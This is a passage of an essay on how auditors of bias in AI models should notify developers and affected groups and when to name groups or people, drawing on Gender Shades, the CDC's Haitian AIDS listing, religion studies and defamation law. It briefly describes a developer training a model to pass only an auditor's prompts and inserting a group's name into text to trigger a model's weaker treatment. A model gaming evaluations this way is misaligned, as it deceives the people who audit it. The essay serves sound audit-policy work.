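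Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar with a much larger discovery. While testing unreleased models, each company found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when, then issued a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. No patch can remove the weaknesses, because they lie in the underlying mathematics, but organizations can switch to the "post-quantum" standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics.

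Readers could therefore act on the statement without knowing the details, but they still had to guess which systems were at risk. Bloomingbit (December 2026), in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, reported a sharp fall in the price of Bitcoin and relayed the Financial Times's finding that one standard used in online finance was safe. The companies also withheld the dates, so outsiders can't judge whether they and the government waited too long.

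If the group that tested M copied this, it might announce, "We have told M's developer about a problem in how M treats one religious group. Details on 1 September." Members of every religion would wonder whether the problem affected them, and none of them would know what to do. The announcement would also do much of the damage of the full finding. News of another software bug does a company little harm because everyone expects bugs, but news that a model mistreats a religion is already an accusation, and nobody can check it without the details. For nine weeks, nobody could check the accusation in CrowdStrike's study either, because its method had not come out.

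### Face-analysis companies that got a warning and then publicity

Bias auditors have given companies notice before. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. They told Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++, about their results before publishing them with the companies' names. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos. The table shows each product's error rate for darker-skinned women.

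| Product | Named in the first audit | Error rate in 2017 | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Their error rates on the full set of photographs also fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, to 0.5% for Microsoft, 1.6% for Face++ and 4.4% for IBM. Amazon's error rate was 8.7% and Kairos's was 6.6%.

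This is good evidence that the named companies fixed a problem they had been slow to notice, but weaker evidence that naming them was the reason, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. Their products were worse than the others in 2018, but may have improved just as much since 2017. The named companies also got a private warning, bad publicity and a description of the test within a few months, so the study can't show which of these led to the fix. The companies may even have tuned their products to photographs like the ones in the test.

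*Gender Shades* also reported a much stronger finding than the one about F. The products misjudged between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. The companies could look up the right answer for each photograph, so they had little to dispute and could start on a fix as soon as they got the results.

### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI models

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a process for findings that are easier to dispute. The developer first publishes a model card, which describes the model's purpose and known limits. A flaw is any unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope stated in the card. Someone who finds one sends the developer sample prompts and answers and explains how they contradict the card. The developer checks the samples and can accept the report, ask for more data or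 reject it. The submitter can appeal a rejection to an independent panel.

The panel is needed because reports about AI models have to be statistically valid. A web server that reveals passwords is clearly flawed, but everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues point out that one email slipping past a spam filter is hardly worth reporting, while a simple method for getting any email past it is. They add that a few failures are so bad that a single case is worth reporting. A submitter may have picked an unrepresentative sample, by accident or to serve an agenda. A developer may use that possibility as an excuse to dismiss a valid report, and in ordinary coordinated disclosure the submitter's only option would then be to argue the case in public.

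Suppose M's developer told the group that its records of real conversations show no difference in the advice given to members of F. The group couldn't verify this, and the developer couldn't publish its users' conversations to prove it. Under the proposal, the panel could examine the records in confidence and decide who was right.

The process depends heavily on the model card. If the card promises little, people have little to report, and Cattell and colleagues concede that the card for Mistral's base model was too sparse to use. A developer that deliberately trained a model to follow a government's line could disclose this in the card and then reject every report about it as intended behavior. The censorship would remain, but users could at least read about it in the card.

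*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarizes *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a broader 2025 proposal by 34 authors. The 2025 proposal includes a standard report form for the system tested, the time, the steps to reproduce the problem and the policy it violates. For problems in a model's answers, the submitter should also report how often relevant prompts produce them. A new coordination center would send each report to everyone who might need to act, including developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and to the public after a delay. One reason for a center is that a flaw in one model often appears in others, yet researchers tend to tell only one company.

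Many developers' terms of service forbid "automatic data collection", which could include sending M 780 pairs of prompts. In the same proposal, Longpre and Appel ask developers to promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules, and to pay for reports of bias as many already pay for reports of security flaws. If a company hasn't promised not to sue, its lawyers could use advance notice to act against the auditor before publication.

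Cattell and colleagues' process has had one large trial, at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024. McGregor and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from OLMo's own safety program decided which reports warranted changes to the model's documentation and paid bounties for them. The institute had agreed to take part, so the trial doesn't show how the process would work with a developer that didn't want the reports.

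Neither proposal has become standard practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the standards for how companies work with outside assessors "nascent" and says that developers can strongly influence what these assessors publish and when. In September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that there were no standards for how evaluators working inside AI companies should report what they find.

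### What assessors with inside access have agreed to

Without a common standard, what these assessors can publish depends on contracts and voluntary codes. SecureBio, an organization that tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, follows AEF-1, a code it helped write with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication. Developers can point out confidential business information for it to remove, but they can't have results removed for looking bad. If SecureBio cuts anything, it tells readers whether the cut matters to its conclusions.

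Anthropic has accepted similar terms. In October it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, the kind of access its employees have (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to the terms Dmytro Syzov (2026) quotes on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

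Auditors' freedom to discuss what a company cuts from their report matters a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company could remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they have to take on trust. In an earlier review of a report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) assessed five redactions individually and noted that one of the passages removed as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive.

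Inside access has not prevented METR from publishing criticism. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. The reviewers revised their review in light of changes they expected Anthropic to make, and METR (2026) published both versions with an appendix on the differences. An auditor who changes a finding after hearing from a developer could do the same, so that readers can judge whether the developer corrected an error or talked the auditor out of a valid finding.

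OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These requests are harmless if the assessors can refuse them. Otherwise, the contracts need a maximum delay, for the same reason that CERT/CC has a 45-day limit.

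The group that tested M has no contract and needs nobody's permission to publish. METR sometimes works this way too. Its evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 involved no cooperation from the company, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The group can still let the developer correct factual errors without letting it influence the conclusions, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for formal audits.

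### An auditor who gave no notice

Brackin (2026), in *Privacy Washing*, chose to name companies without telling them beforehand. He looked for companies whose privacy policies contradict themselves, for example by promising not to sell personal information and later describing how they share it with advertisers. Three AI models judged each suspicious pair of sentences, and a contradiction counted as confirmed if a majority agreed. Among 123 policies collected in 2026, the models confirmed at least one contradiction for 15 companies.

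He acknowledges this and gives his reasons. Readers can check the findings against the policies only if they know whose policies they are. The policies are public, and he quotes them or makes them traceable. He also presents the findings as unconfirmed candidates, not accusations of illegal or deliberate conduct. He writes that the companies should get notice and time to respond if experts validate the method and he reframes the findings as signs of legal violations.

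So the companies would get a chance to reply only once the findings were fairly reliable. They should get it earlier, while the findings are unconfirmed and most likely to contain errors that the companies could point out. No human expert had validated the panel's verdicts, and Brackin warns that any individual finding may be a false positive. When he repeated the analysis seven months later with different models, nine of the 15 companies came up again and 16 new ones appeared. These changes show how much a company's place on the list depended on the setup. They don't show that the six companies that dropped out were wrongly accused, because he had changed several parts of the method at once, and for some companies the new design partly guaranteed that the old finding would not recur. Brackin also discloses that he founded a company that develops technology for analyzing privacy policies,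 which is another reason to let someone else look for mistakes first.

Brackin's best argument is that the evidence is public. If he has misread a company's policy, anyone can check it. The group that tested M can't rely on this, because its finding is about how M behaves, and M's answers vary from one run to the next. The case for giving notice is therefore stronger for audits of AI models than for Brackin's study.

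### Where a bias finding differs from a security flaw

This leaves open how long the notice should be. Security researchers chose 45 or 90 days for reasons that may not apply to M.

Security researchers delay disclosure mainly to keep the flaw from attackers. Hardly anyone could exploit the news that M gives worse career advice to members of F, and while the auditors stay silent, more members receive that advice without knowing to get a second opinion. Project Zero's policy allows only seven days once the harm has begun, which suggests a short wait here too. By contrast, if DeepSeek-R1 really writes weaker code for Tibetan organizations, as CrowdStrike reported, a hacker who reads the study knows whose websites to try. But the organizations could also act on the news by having someone inspect their code, so an early public warning that held back the specific flaws would make sense, much as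 it did for cryptography.

The deadlines also reflect how long it takes to write a patch. Some fixes to a model take minutes, as when xAI deleted a line from Grok's system prompt. If the problem comes from training, the developer may need to retrain the model and may not know what to change. A developer in a hurry could also train M to treat F fairly only on the auditor's own prompts. SecureBio guards against a similar problem by keeping some of its test questions entirely private and checking whether models do worse on those. The group could send M's developer half of its new pairs and keep the other half to test any fix.

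A patch is also supposed to replace the faulty version, but nobody can recall a model once the developer has released its weights. If DeepSeek published a better version of R1, companies around the world would go on running the old one. The auditor has no list of these companies, so a public announcement is the only way to reach them all. An announcement can also lead to fixes that don't depend on the developer, since anyone with the weights can alter them, as Hirundo did with Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder.

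Coordinated disclosure also assumes that the developer made an honest mistake and will want to correct it. A developer that favored a politician on purpose could use the notice period to change the model quietly and then say that nobody can reproduce the finding. Users usually can't see which version of an online model they are talking to, and Cattell and colleagues warn that a problem is no longer reproducible once the developer has fixed it. The auditor should therefore secure the evidence before sending the notice, ideally by having a second laboratory run the same prompts and keep its own dated records. If the model's weights can be downloaded, keeping a copy is enough. The auditor then loses little by notifying a developer it suspects, and the developer may have an innocent explanation.

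The last difference is who takes part. The security process involves the researcher, the company, a coordinator and eventually the public. Even the long list of recipients in Longpre and Appel's proposal has no separate category for the people a bias harms or favors. Unlike a flaw in a web browser, a finding about Senator Vale raises the question of whom the AI system favors, and both she and the colleague who got the better summaries will have to answer questions about a test they had no part in.

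The best remaining reason to give advance notice is that the auditor may be wrong, since there are fewer attackers to worry about and no standard patch to wait for. The notice period should be as long as it takes to check the finding. M's developer can run 780 new pairs at least as fast as the group can, so two weeks leaves enough time for the request to reach the right person and for a considered reply.

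### What each party should hear, and when

The following timetable would suit an ordinary finding, one that the auditor has already repeated and that puts nobody in immediate danger.

| Party | Working days before publication | What the auditor sends | What the auditor asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10 | The draft, the method and half of the prompts and answers | Is anything factually wrong? Can you reproduce it? Do you know the cause? |
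| Host | 10 | The same material, if the test ran on its service | Do you add a filter or a system prompt? Which version do you run? |
| Beneficiary | 5 | The passages that name it and the limits of the finding | Do you have any connection with the developer that readers should know about? |
| Target | 5 | The finding, its size and its limits | Have we described you correctly? Do you know of anything that would explain this? |

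The developer needs enough material to repeat the test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, reports that repeating an evaluation often exposes coding errors, biased scoring or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. It adds that repeating one requires a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The MATS researchers lacked these when they tried to repeat CrowdStrike's study. A notice that contains only the headline result would put M's developer in the same position.

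If the developer finds a real error in the audit, the auditor should correct or withdraw the finding. If the developer confirms the problem and will release a fix within days, the auditor can wait for the fix, as Project Zero does for up to 14 days. A longer delay would mostly spare the developer embarrassment. The auditor should publish even after a fix, because people who have already acted on M's advice may want to reconsider. If the developer doesn't reply, the auditor should publish on the planned date and tell readers that the developer didn't reply.

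An auditor should notify a model's host and its developer at the same time, because either may be responsible for what the other seems to have done. For instance, if Arbabi and Kerschbaum had asked DeepSeek and Amazon about their two versions of R1, either company might have been able to explain the difference. An auditor can't contact every company that runs an open model, so it can reasonably notify only the hosts whose services it tested.

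The beneficiary may be the only party besides the developer that can say whether the two have a contract or a common investor. The auditor should ask neutrally and report the answer. Doing so may also help the auditor if the beneficiary later sues. This duty applies to beneficiaries that the text singles out. Elbouanani and colleagues ranked 1,200 companies, and writing to all of them would have achieved little, but an auditor who names Google in the headline of a press release has good reason to write to Google.

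Security researchers tell users last because telling them also tells attackers. That reason doesn't apply to most bias findings, and the target has the most to gain from an early warning. The remaining reason to wait is that the finding may be false and upset people for nothing. The table therefore gives the developer a week to find mistakes before the auditor approaches the target. A politician like Senator Vale has an office that can reply. A religion usually has several organizations that disagree about who speaks for it, so the auditor might contact more than one and should not treat any answer as the consent of every member.

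None of the four gets a veto, and an auditor should shorten the timetable when waiting is dangerous. If Vale's election were ten days away, two days' notice to everyone would be enough for a reply and would leave voters a week to use the information. The auditor should also give no advance notice to a beneficiary that might retaliate. With a finding like Potash's about Simon Cheng, five days' notice to the Chinese government might put an activist, or a researcher's relatives in China, at risk, so the auditor could ask it for comment on the day of publication instead.

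## Naming a religious, ethnic or national group

When the notice period ends, the auditor has to decide whether to name F in the published report. Members of F can't act on the finding unless they know it is about them. But the report will also reach employers, neighbors and people who already dislike F.

### How a report can hurt the group

Researchers usually have to repeat a stereotype to measure it. Israelsen and colleagues recount that in 2021 Abid and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, prompts about several religions. It mentioned terrorism, assault or other violence in 66% of its completions about Muslims, compared with 5% to 15% for other religions. Everyone who repeats this result puts Muslims and terrorism in the same sentence, and some readers will remember the association but forget that the finding was a criticism of the model.

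A report can also make a group seem controversial. CrowdStrike's title uses the term "political triggers", which covers the names of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but a Uyghur bakery that wants a website isn't making a political statement. A software company that reads the study might leave such names out of its prompts, which would help, but it might instead turn away customers like the bakery.

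Some findings can be quoted by both sides of a political dispute. Elbouanani and colleagues found that models treated Israel more favorably than the average country on three tasks (a mean score of 0.149). On a fourth task, judging whether a country had broken international law, Israel's score was −0.427. Campaigners could cite the same paper to claim that AI favors Israel or that AI is prejudiced against it.

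Finally, a report could show others how to cause the bad treatment. If mentioning F makes M write weaker answers, someone could secretly add a mention of F to a rival's job application before an employer asks M to assess it. Potash's search found single paragraphs that made a Chinese provider reject a whole prompt, and anyone could paste one into a document to stop that provider's model from reading it.

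Not naming the group can also harm its members. Members of F would go on taking M's career advice and might blame themselves for its tone. Israelsen and colleagues cite an argument by Jones and colleagues that people can attribute open prejudice to the person who shows it, but may take subtle unfair treatment as a sign of their own failings. Not naming the group also makes a fix harder to check. After developers had tuned models to remove open bias against Muslims, other researchers tried prompts with common Muslim names and found that a less obvious bias remained. They knew where to look because earlier researchers had named the group.

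### Haitians and the AIDS list

Health officials faced the same choice with AIDS, with far more at stake. In 1982, before anyone knew what caused the disease, the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) named four risk factors for it, according to the AIDS research foundation amfAR: male homosexuality, intravenous drug use, hemophilia and Haitian origin.

Haverkos (2019), who wrote the CDC's first definition of AIDS, describes how he learned of the Haitian cases. He reviewed the records of nine patients in Miami, and two Haitian-born doctors told him that their patients were neither gay men nor drug users. Later he visited Haiti, where doctors asked his delegation why the CDC had listed a whole nation and asked it to take Haitians off the list. Haverkos answered that something different about Haitians might reveal the cause of the disease, and asked the doctors to look for it. They told him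 repeatedly about the hardships that the listing had caused.

In March 1983, CDC's *Prevention of Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)* asked members of every group it listed, including "Haitian entrants to the United States", to stop giving blood. It admitted that "very little is known about risk factors for Haitians with AIDS" and that each group included many people at little risk. These hedges were accurate, but an employer or landlord could not tell from them which Haitians were at risk.

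The request about blood was easier to defend than the list. There was no test for the disease, infected people could look healthy, and over 60% of patients diagnosed more than a year earlier had died. Asking too many people not to donate for a while was a minor harm compared with the risk of infecting patients who needed transfusions. But the public drew a broader conclusion, that Haitians were dangerous.

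By February 1985 Haitians made up 3% of 8,597 reported AIDS cases, or about 260 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reason Sought for Disease Among Island's People*. A psychiatrist told the newspaper that a teenager had killed himself after his girlfriend and friends learned he was Haitian. One secondhand account can't establish why he died, but it suggests how much some Haitians feared the label. The uncertainty also led to speculation, and a doctor who had studied ten patients in Brooklyn suggested that voodoo practices might spread the disease. The CDC had listed Haitians as a risk group on thin evidence, but a CDC adviser said they would remain one until statistics proved otherwise.

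That evidence came from comparing Haitians with other Haitians. In 1984, Creole-speaking interviewers questioned 55 Haitian-born AIDS patients in Miami and New York and 242 Haitian-born people without the disease. The men with AIDS were more likely to have had sex with prostitutes and to have had gonorrhea or syphilis. The CDC concluded that heterosexual sex had spread the disease. By May 1985 it had stopped listing Haitians as a major risk group. But after finding a few cases among men from other islands, it began using the label "born in the Caribbean", which spread the suspicion to more people. It did not move these patients into the category for heterosexual transmission until August 1986.

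The CDC had therefore noticed a real cluster of cases but given it a misleading name. "Risk factor" suggested that being Haitian caused the disease, which it did not. Haverkos now believes that these patients were the first clusters clearly linked to heterosexual transmission, so investigators were right to record where patients came from, and doctors who treated Haitians needed to know. But this doesn't show that the public needed a list that named a nationality.

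Removing the label did not undo the damage. In April 1990, Haitian-American organizations led a march of tens of thousands of people in Brooklyn against a federal ban on Haitian blood donations, according to the National Library of Medicine. In focus groups for *Bon bagay (good stuff)*, a much later study of HIV prevention, a Haitian participant still spoke of being blamed for the disease and marginalized. Nobody can say how much of this came from the list rather than the prejudice that Haitian refugees already faced. But the protests and memories are good evidence that a correction has less reach than the accusation.

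### What a disease name can do

In May 2015, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2015) asked scientists, governments and the media to name new diseases more carefully. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to rethink how we name diseases* (2015) summarizes the terms to avoid, which are those that refer to places, people, animals, cultures or occupations. WHO's Keiji Fukuda said some names had provoked a backlash against religious or ethnic communities and led people to slaughter farm animals needlessly.

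WHO preferred disease names that plainly describe symptoms. According to the extract in NEJM's *WHO Guidelines on Naming Diseases Are Well-Meaning, Sensible — But Kind of Boring* (2015), a name could also include whom the disease affects, but only "when robust information is available". Auditors could apply the same condition before naming a group in a preliminary finding.

WHO warned in the same note that a common name is hard to change once it has spread online, so whoever first reports a disease should choose its name well. Monkeypox, for example, was already listed as a name to avoid in 2015, but WHO adopted "mpox" only in November 2022, after people had reported racist and stigmatizing language during that year's outbreak. It allowed a year for the old name to fade out. The outbreak was well past its peak by the time of the change, so any later drop in abuse could be due to the new name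 or to less news about the disease. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether renaming works. In general, there is better evidence that bad names do harm than that good names prevent it.

Throughout the mpox outbreak, health officials kept telling men who have sex with men that they were at higher risk, so that they could get vaccinated. WHO could rename the disease without hiding who was catching it. An auditor can likewise name a finding after the model's behavior. For example, the title can be "M gives weaker career advice to some religious users", and the text can say that the users were members of F. If the finding had a catchy label like "the F penalty", people would associate the problem with F for years, even if the developer fixed M within a week.

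### A ranking of countries

Elbouanani and colleagues had to decide whether to publish their scores for individual countries. They gave models sentences that contained enough evidence for a correct answer. In one, a country announces an ambitious plan but cannot support its funding claims when partners ask for verification. The right label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria, so a model that changes its answer when the name changes is relying on reputation. Sweden had the highest overall score, +0.62, and North Korea had the lowest, −1.26. The next lowest were the Gaza Strip and Syria.

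The researchers acknowledged that publishing negative scores might reinforce "the very stereotypes we aim to expose". They published anyway, arguing that nobody will detect or fix such failures if researchers hide them. They also wrote in the caption of the map on their first page that the scores describe the models, not the countries. The caption is a good place for this warning because people who copy the map may copy the caption too.

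Their argument is a good one against suppressing the whole study, but it doesn't show that a paper needs to list the worst-scoring countries. Their broader finding was that Western industrialized nations averaged 0.277 and the Global South −0.053. They could have led with this and left the individual scores in the data, where a Syrian aid group could still find Syria's score. The list makes the paper more vivid, but it is also the part that someone hostile to Syrians would most like to share.

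### What the studies of religion found, and what the press made of them

The conversion study by Israelsen and colleagues shows how hard it is to control how others retell a finding. On average, the 20 models favored Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and disfavored Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model would encourage someone to become a Jehovah's Witness were 67% lower than for Catholicism, and the odds that it would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher. The researchers were confident that the pattern was real but declined to call it bias.

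They also warned against applying the averages to any one model. The models did not broadly agree on nine of the 14 categories. Buddhism's average was nearly even only because Grok 4.20 and GPT 5.4, among others, strongly disfavored it while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored it. A Buddhist who read only the average would wrongly conclude that these four models treat Buddhism neutrally.

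The caution about bias disappeared before journalists covered the research. Brigham Young University (BYU), which led the project, announced in its press release that the models had "clear and consistent biases". Religion News Service's headline, *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026), followed naturally from that. But Christianity Daily's *Study finds AI models most favor agnosticism* reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same project.

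The two headlines rest on different measures. The researchers' measure of preference is a religion's score for joining minus its score for leaving.

In an invented example on the seven-point scale, agnosticism scores 5.2 for joining and 5.6 for leaving, while Catholicism scores 5.0 and 4.0. Agnosticism has the higher score for joining, but its preference score (joining minus leaving) is −0.4, compared with +1.0 for Catholicism. Something similar happened in the real data, where models readily supported both joining and leaving the nonreligious positions. Premier Christian News reported that 70% of answers about becoming agnostic were positive, against 61% for Catholicism and 3.1% for Jehovah's Witnesses. A sentence such as "models encouraged people both to become agnostic and to stop being agnostic" would have prevented the confusion.

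In a companion study, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested whether models mention religion at all by putting 150 questions about subjects such as grief, marriage and honesty to 27 models. They also asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect the answers to mention religion. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reported that people expected a mention 45% to 59% of the time, depending on the topic, while models provided one 5% to 16% of the time.

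That gap is large partly because the researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between people and models, so the figures don't describe ordinary questions. Across the full set, people's average rating was about 3 out of 5, which meant "maybe". Wingate and colleagues wrote that they did not interpret the results as evidence of anti-religious bias. Yet BYU's headline said that AI models "ignore" religion, and a Notre Dame professor in the same consortium spoke of AI that "actively excludes religious voices". Twelve days after the launch, Mac Ghlionn (2026) used the research in *Secular bias, fake faith* to warn readers of a conservative website about chatbot "Christianity".

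Some of the dispute was unavoidable. One of the paper's two sample questions is "How old is the universe?" The model answered 13.8 billion years and got no credit because it had not mentioned religion. Many believers and nonbelievers would call that a complete answer, while others would want a reference to creation. An auditor who calls the omission a bias takes a side, whatever the results. Brown (2026), in *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, avoided most of this by reporting "repeated differences" in how models treated conversions and describing the omission of religion as a separate problem.

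### Consulting members of the group

Members of a group can catch mistakes that outsiders would miss. Rabbi Daniel Feldman of Yeshiva University, a member of the same consortium, said he was weary of hearing that kosher food is food blessed by a rabbi, according to Deseret News' *Studies find religious bias in AI models* (2026). An auditor with this misconception could write it into a scoring rule and mark correct answers wrong. A member of F might notice that the prompts used a name for the religion that only its critics use. The name alone could explain M's weaker answers, and adding more pairs with the same name would not reveal the problem.

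Deciding whom to ask is harder. The consortium's four universities are Baptist, Latter-day Saint, Catholic and Jewish. It has said it is reaching out to leaders of other religions, but none of the four represents Jehovah's Witnesses, whom the models treated worst. Even Witnesses and former Witnesses would disagree with each other. Current members may call a model's warnings about the organization slander, while former members may call them the most useful thing a chatbot could tell someone who wants to join. Brown quotes the founder of a chatbot for Shia Muslims, who built it because general models often lacked the context to answer a Shia Muslim accurately. An auditor who consulted only one Sunni organization about "Muslims" would be unlikely to hear about this problem.

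A group's representatives can also be wrong about the facts. In early 1985 the head of the Haitian Coalition on AIDS rightly insisted that nationality did not cause the disease, but named homosexual promiscuity as the main factor. In the CDC's interviews, only one of the 45 male patients said he was homosexual, though others may have hidden it because homosexuality was taboo in Haiti. Claims that a group's representatives make to an auditor are leads to check, as a developer's explanations are.

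Consultation need not cause much delay if the auditor asks about names and prompts before running the second test. Pressure from leaders is a bigger problem, since they may want to bury a finding because they fear attention, or inflate it because it supports a cause. Josh Coates is a coauthor of both religion studies and runs a foundation that helped fund the one on omission. According to Deseret News, he said at a consortium meeting in Athens that faith leaders could use the data to tell AI companies, "We're not hysterical". The consortium released its findings alongside a speech by a Latter-day Saint apostle, who said that AI "amplifies and compounds religious bias at scale". None of this makes the measurements wrong, and religious universities have good reasons to study religion. But the people closest to the cause used the word "bias" more freely than the papers did.

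An auditor can limit the pressure by finalizing the analysis before consulting anyone, then asking only whether the report is accurate, clear and likely to cause harm. The published version should state whom the auditor consulted, what interest they had in the findings and where they disagreed.

### Name, category or private report

An auditor who writes "a religious minority" to avoid naming F will often make a false claim. In the conversion study, the models on average favored the Bahá'í Faith and strongly disfavored Jehovah's Witnesses, though the researchers had classed both as "minority religions". A report that models disfavor minority religions would have alarmed Bahá'ís for no reason and left Jehovah's Witnesses unsure whether they were included. A claim about a category is accurate only if the auditor tested the category itself, as Elbouanani and colleagues did when they compared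 Western countries with the Global South.

When a signal is weak, it makes sense to report it privately to those who can act on it. After the first 200 pairs, there is a 50% chance that the problem is real. M's developer can investigate at that point, but members of F could do little with the information. In 1982 the CDC could have put more of its effort into alerting doctors who treated Haitians, though it could not have kept the request about blood private, because donors had to hear it. A private report needs a date for the next decision, or the finding may stay private indefinitely. The auditor should also have a public version ready in case the finding leaks.

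Naming a group is right when its members need the name to protect themselves and a second test has confirmed the finding. If the 780 new pairs confirm the result, the team that tested M should name F, give the size of the difference in the same sentence, and leave M's most insulting answers out of the summary.

Falun Gong is a harder case. China banned the movement in 1999 and persecutes its followers, so they have more reason than most to want a warning. But followers founded the *Epoch Times*, a newspaper that campaigns against the Chinese Communist Party and would have an obvious interest in a story about a hostile Chinese model. Replacing the group's name with a category would not hide its identity, because "a spiritual movement that China bans" clearly identifies Falun Gong. A private report to DeepSeek would not be enough either, since a Chinese company may not be free to fix the problem.

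The auditor should therefore name Falun Gong, but report CrowdStrike's two findings about it, the refusals and the weaker code, separately. Users can see a refusal and switch to another model, so they hardly need a warning about it. They most need to hear about the weaker code because security flaws are hard to spot, but that finding has less published evidence. The auditor should tell followers that the flaws are unconfirmed and suggest that they have someone inspect any code DeepSeek-R1 has written for them, which is worth doing even if the finding turns out to be false.

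The auditor could consult a Falun Gong follower outside China who runs a small business or website and has no role in the movement's media, and a scholar who studies the movement but doesn't belong to it. The auditor should not contact followers inside China, because a message about the study could endanger them. The *Epoch Times* should get the report at the same time as other newspapers. Auditors who dislike its politics should still include Falun Gong in the report, because a follower who runs an online shop may never have written for the paper and would still have the insecure code.

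## Naming a person or a company: what defamation law asks of an auditor

If an auditor falsely reported that M gives members of F worse advice, M's developer could sue, but no member of F could. Defamation law protects the reputations of identifiable people and companies against false statements, and it applies to auditors as much as to newspapers. Libel is defamation in writing, so it covers nearly everything an auditor publishes. The rules differ greatly between the United States and England and Wales. This section describes them in general terms and is not legal advice. An auditor who expects a dispute should see a lawyer before publishing.

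Suppose an auditor asks M to assess politician P and her main rival, 200 times each. M praises P in 130 answers and the rival in 100. The auditor could write any of these sentences:

1. M praised P more often than her rival.
2. M is biased toward P.
3. M's developer built in the bias.
4. P arranged it.

Only the first describes what the auditor measured.

### What a claimant has to prove

In the United States, a defamation claimant generally has to show that the defendant made a false and damaging statement about them to someone else, and was at fault in doing so. States word these requirements differently. Delaware has five elements, according to Judge Adams's ruling in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026): the statement was defamatory, it was published to a third party, it referred to the claimant, the third party understood it to be defamatory, and the claimant was injured.

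The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama official sued over small errors in a civil rights advertisement. The Supreme Court ruled that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court later extended the rule to other public figures. Private people usually have to prove only negligence.

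Recklessness depends on what the publisher privately thought. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court required evidence that the defendant had serious doubts about the statement's truth. An auditor with a preliminary signal nearly always has such doubts. If the auditor estimates in its notes a 45% chance that M reliably favors P, but states it as fact in its report, the developer's lawyers can use the notes as evidence of actual malice. The notes would be much weaker evidence if the auditor had included the 45% estimate in the report.

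Claimants have to prove less under English law. The statement must refer to the claimant, reach someone else and be defamatory, and under the *Defamation Act 2013* it must have caused, or be likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. The court presumes that a defamatory statement is false, so the defendant has to prove it true or find another defense. In *Lachaux* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that claimants must use facts to show serious harm, including the publication's actual effect on them, and can't rely on the words alone. Wilson, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Defamation Act 2013*, quote Lord Sumption's explanation in that case that Parliament wanted to change rules widely thought to favor reputation too heavily over free expression.

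| | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | On matters of public concern, the claimant usually has to prove the statement false | The defendant has to prove it substantially true |
| Fault | Actual malice for public figures, usually negligence for private people | The claimant need not prove any |
| Harm | Many states presume it for accusations of crime | Serious harm, which for a business means serious financial loss |
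| Legal costs | Each side usually pays its own | The loser usually pays most of the winner's |

### Who could sue over each sentence

| Sentence | Who could sue | What the auditor has to support it |
|---|---|---|
| M praised P more often | The developer, if the count is wrong | The answers and their scores |
| M is biased toward P | The developer | The same figures, and a judgment that readers can check |
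| The developer built in the bias | The developer, and perhaps the members of a small team | Nothing from these tests |
| P arranged it | P and the developer | Nothing |

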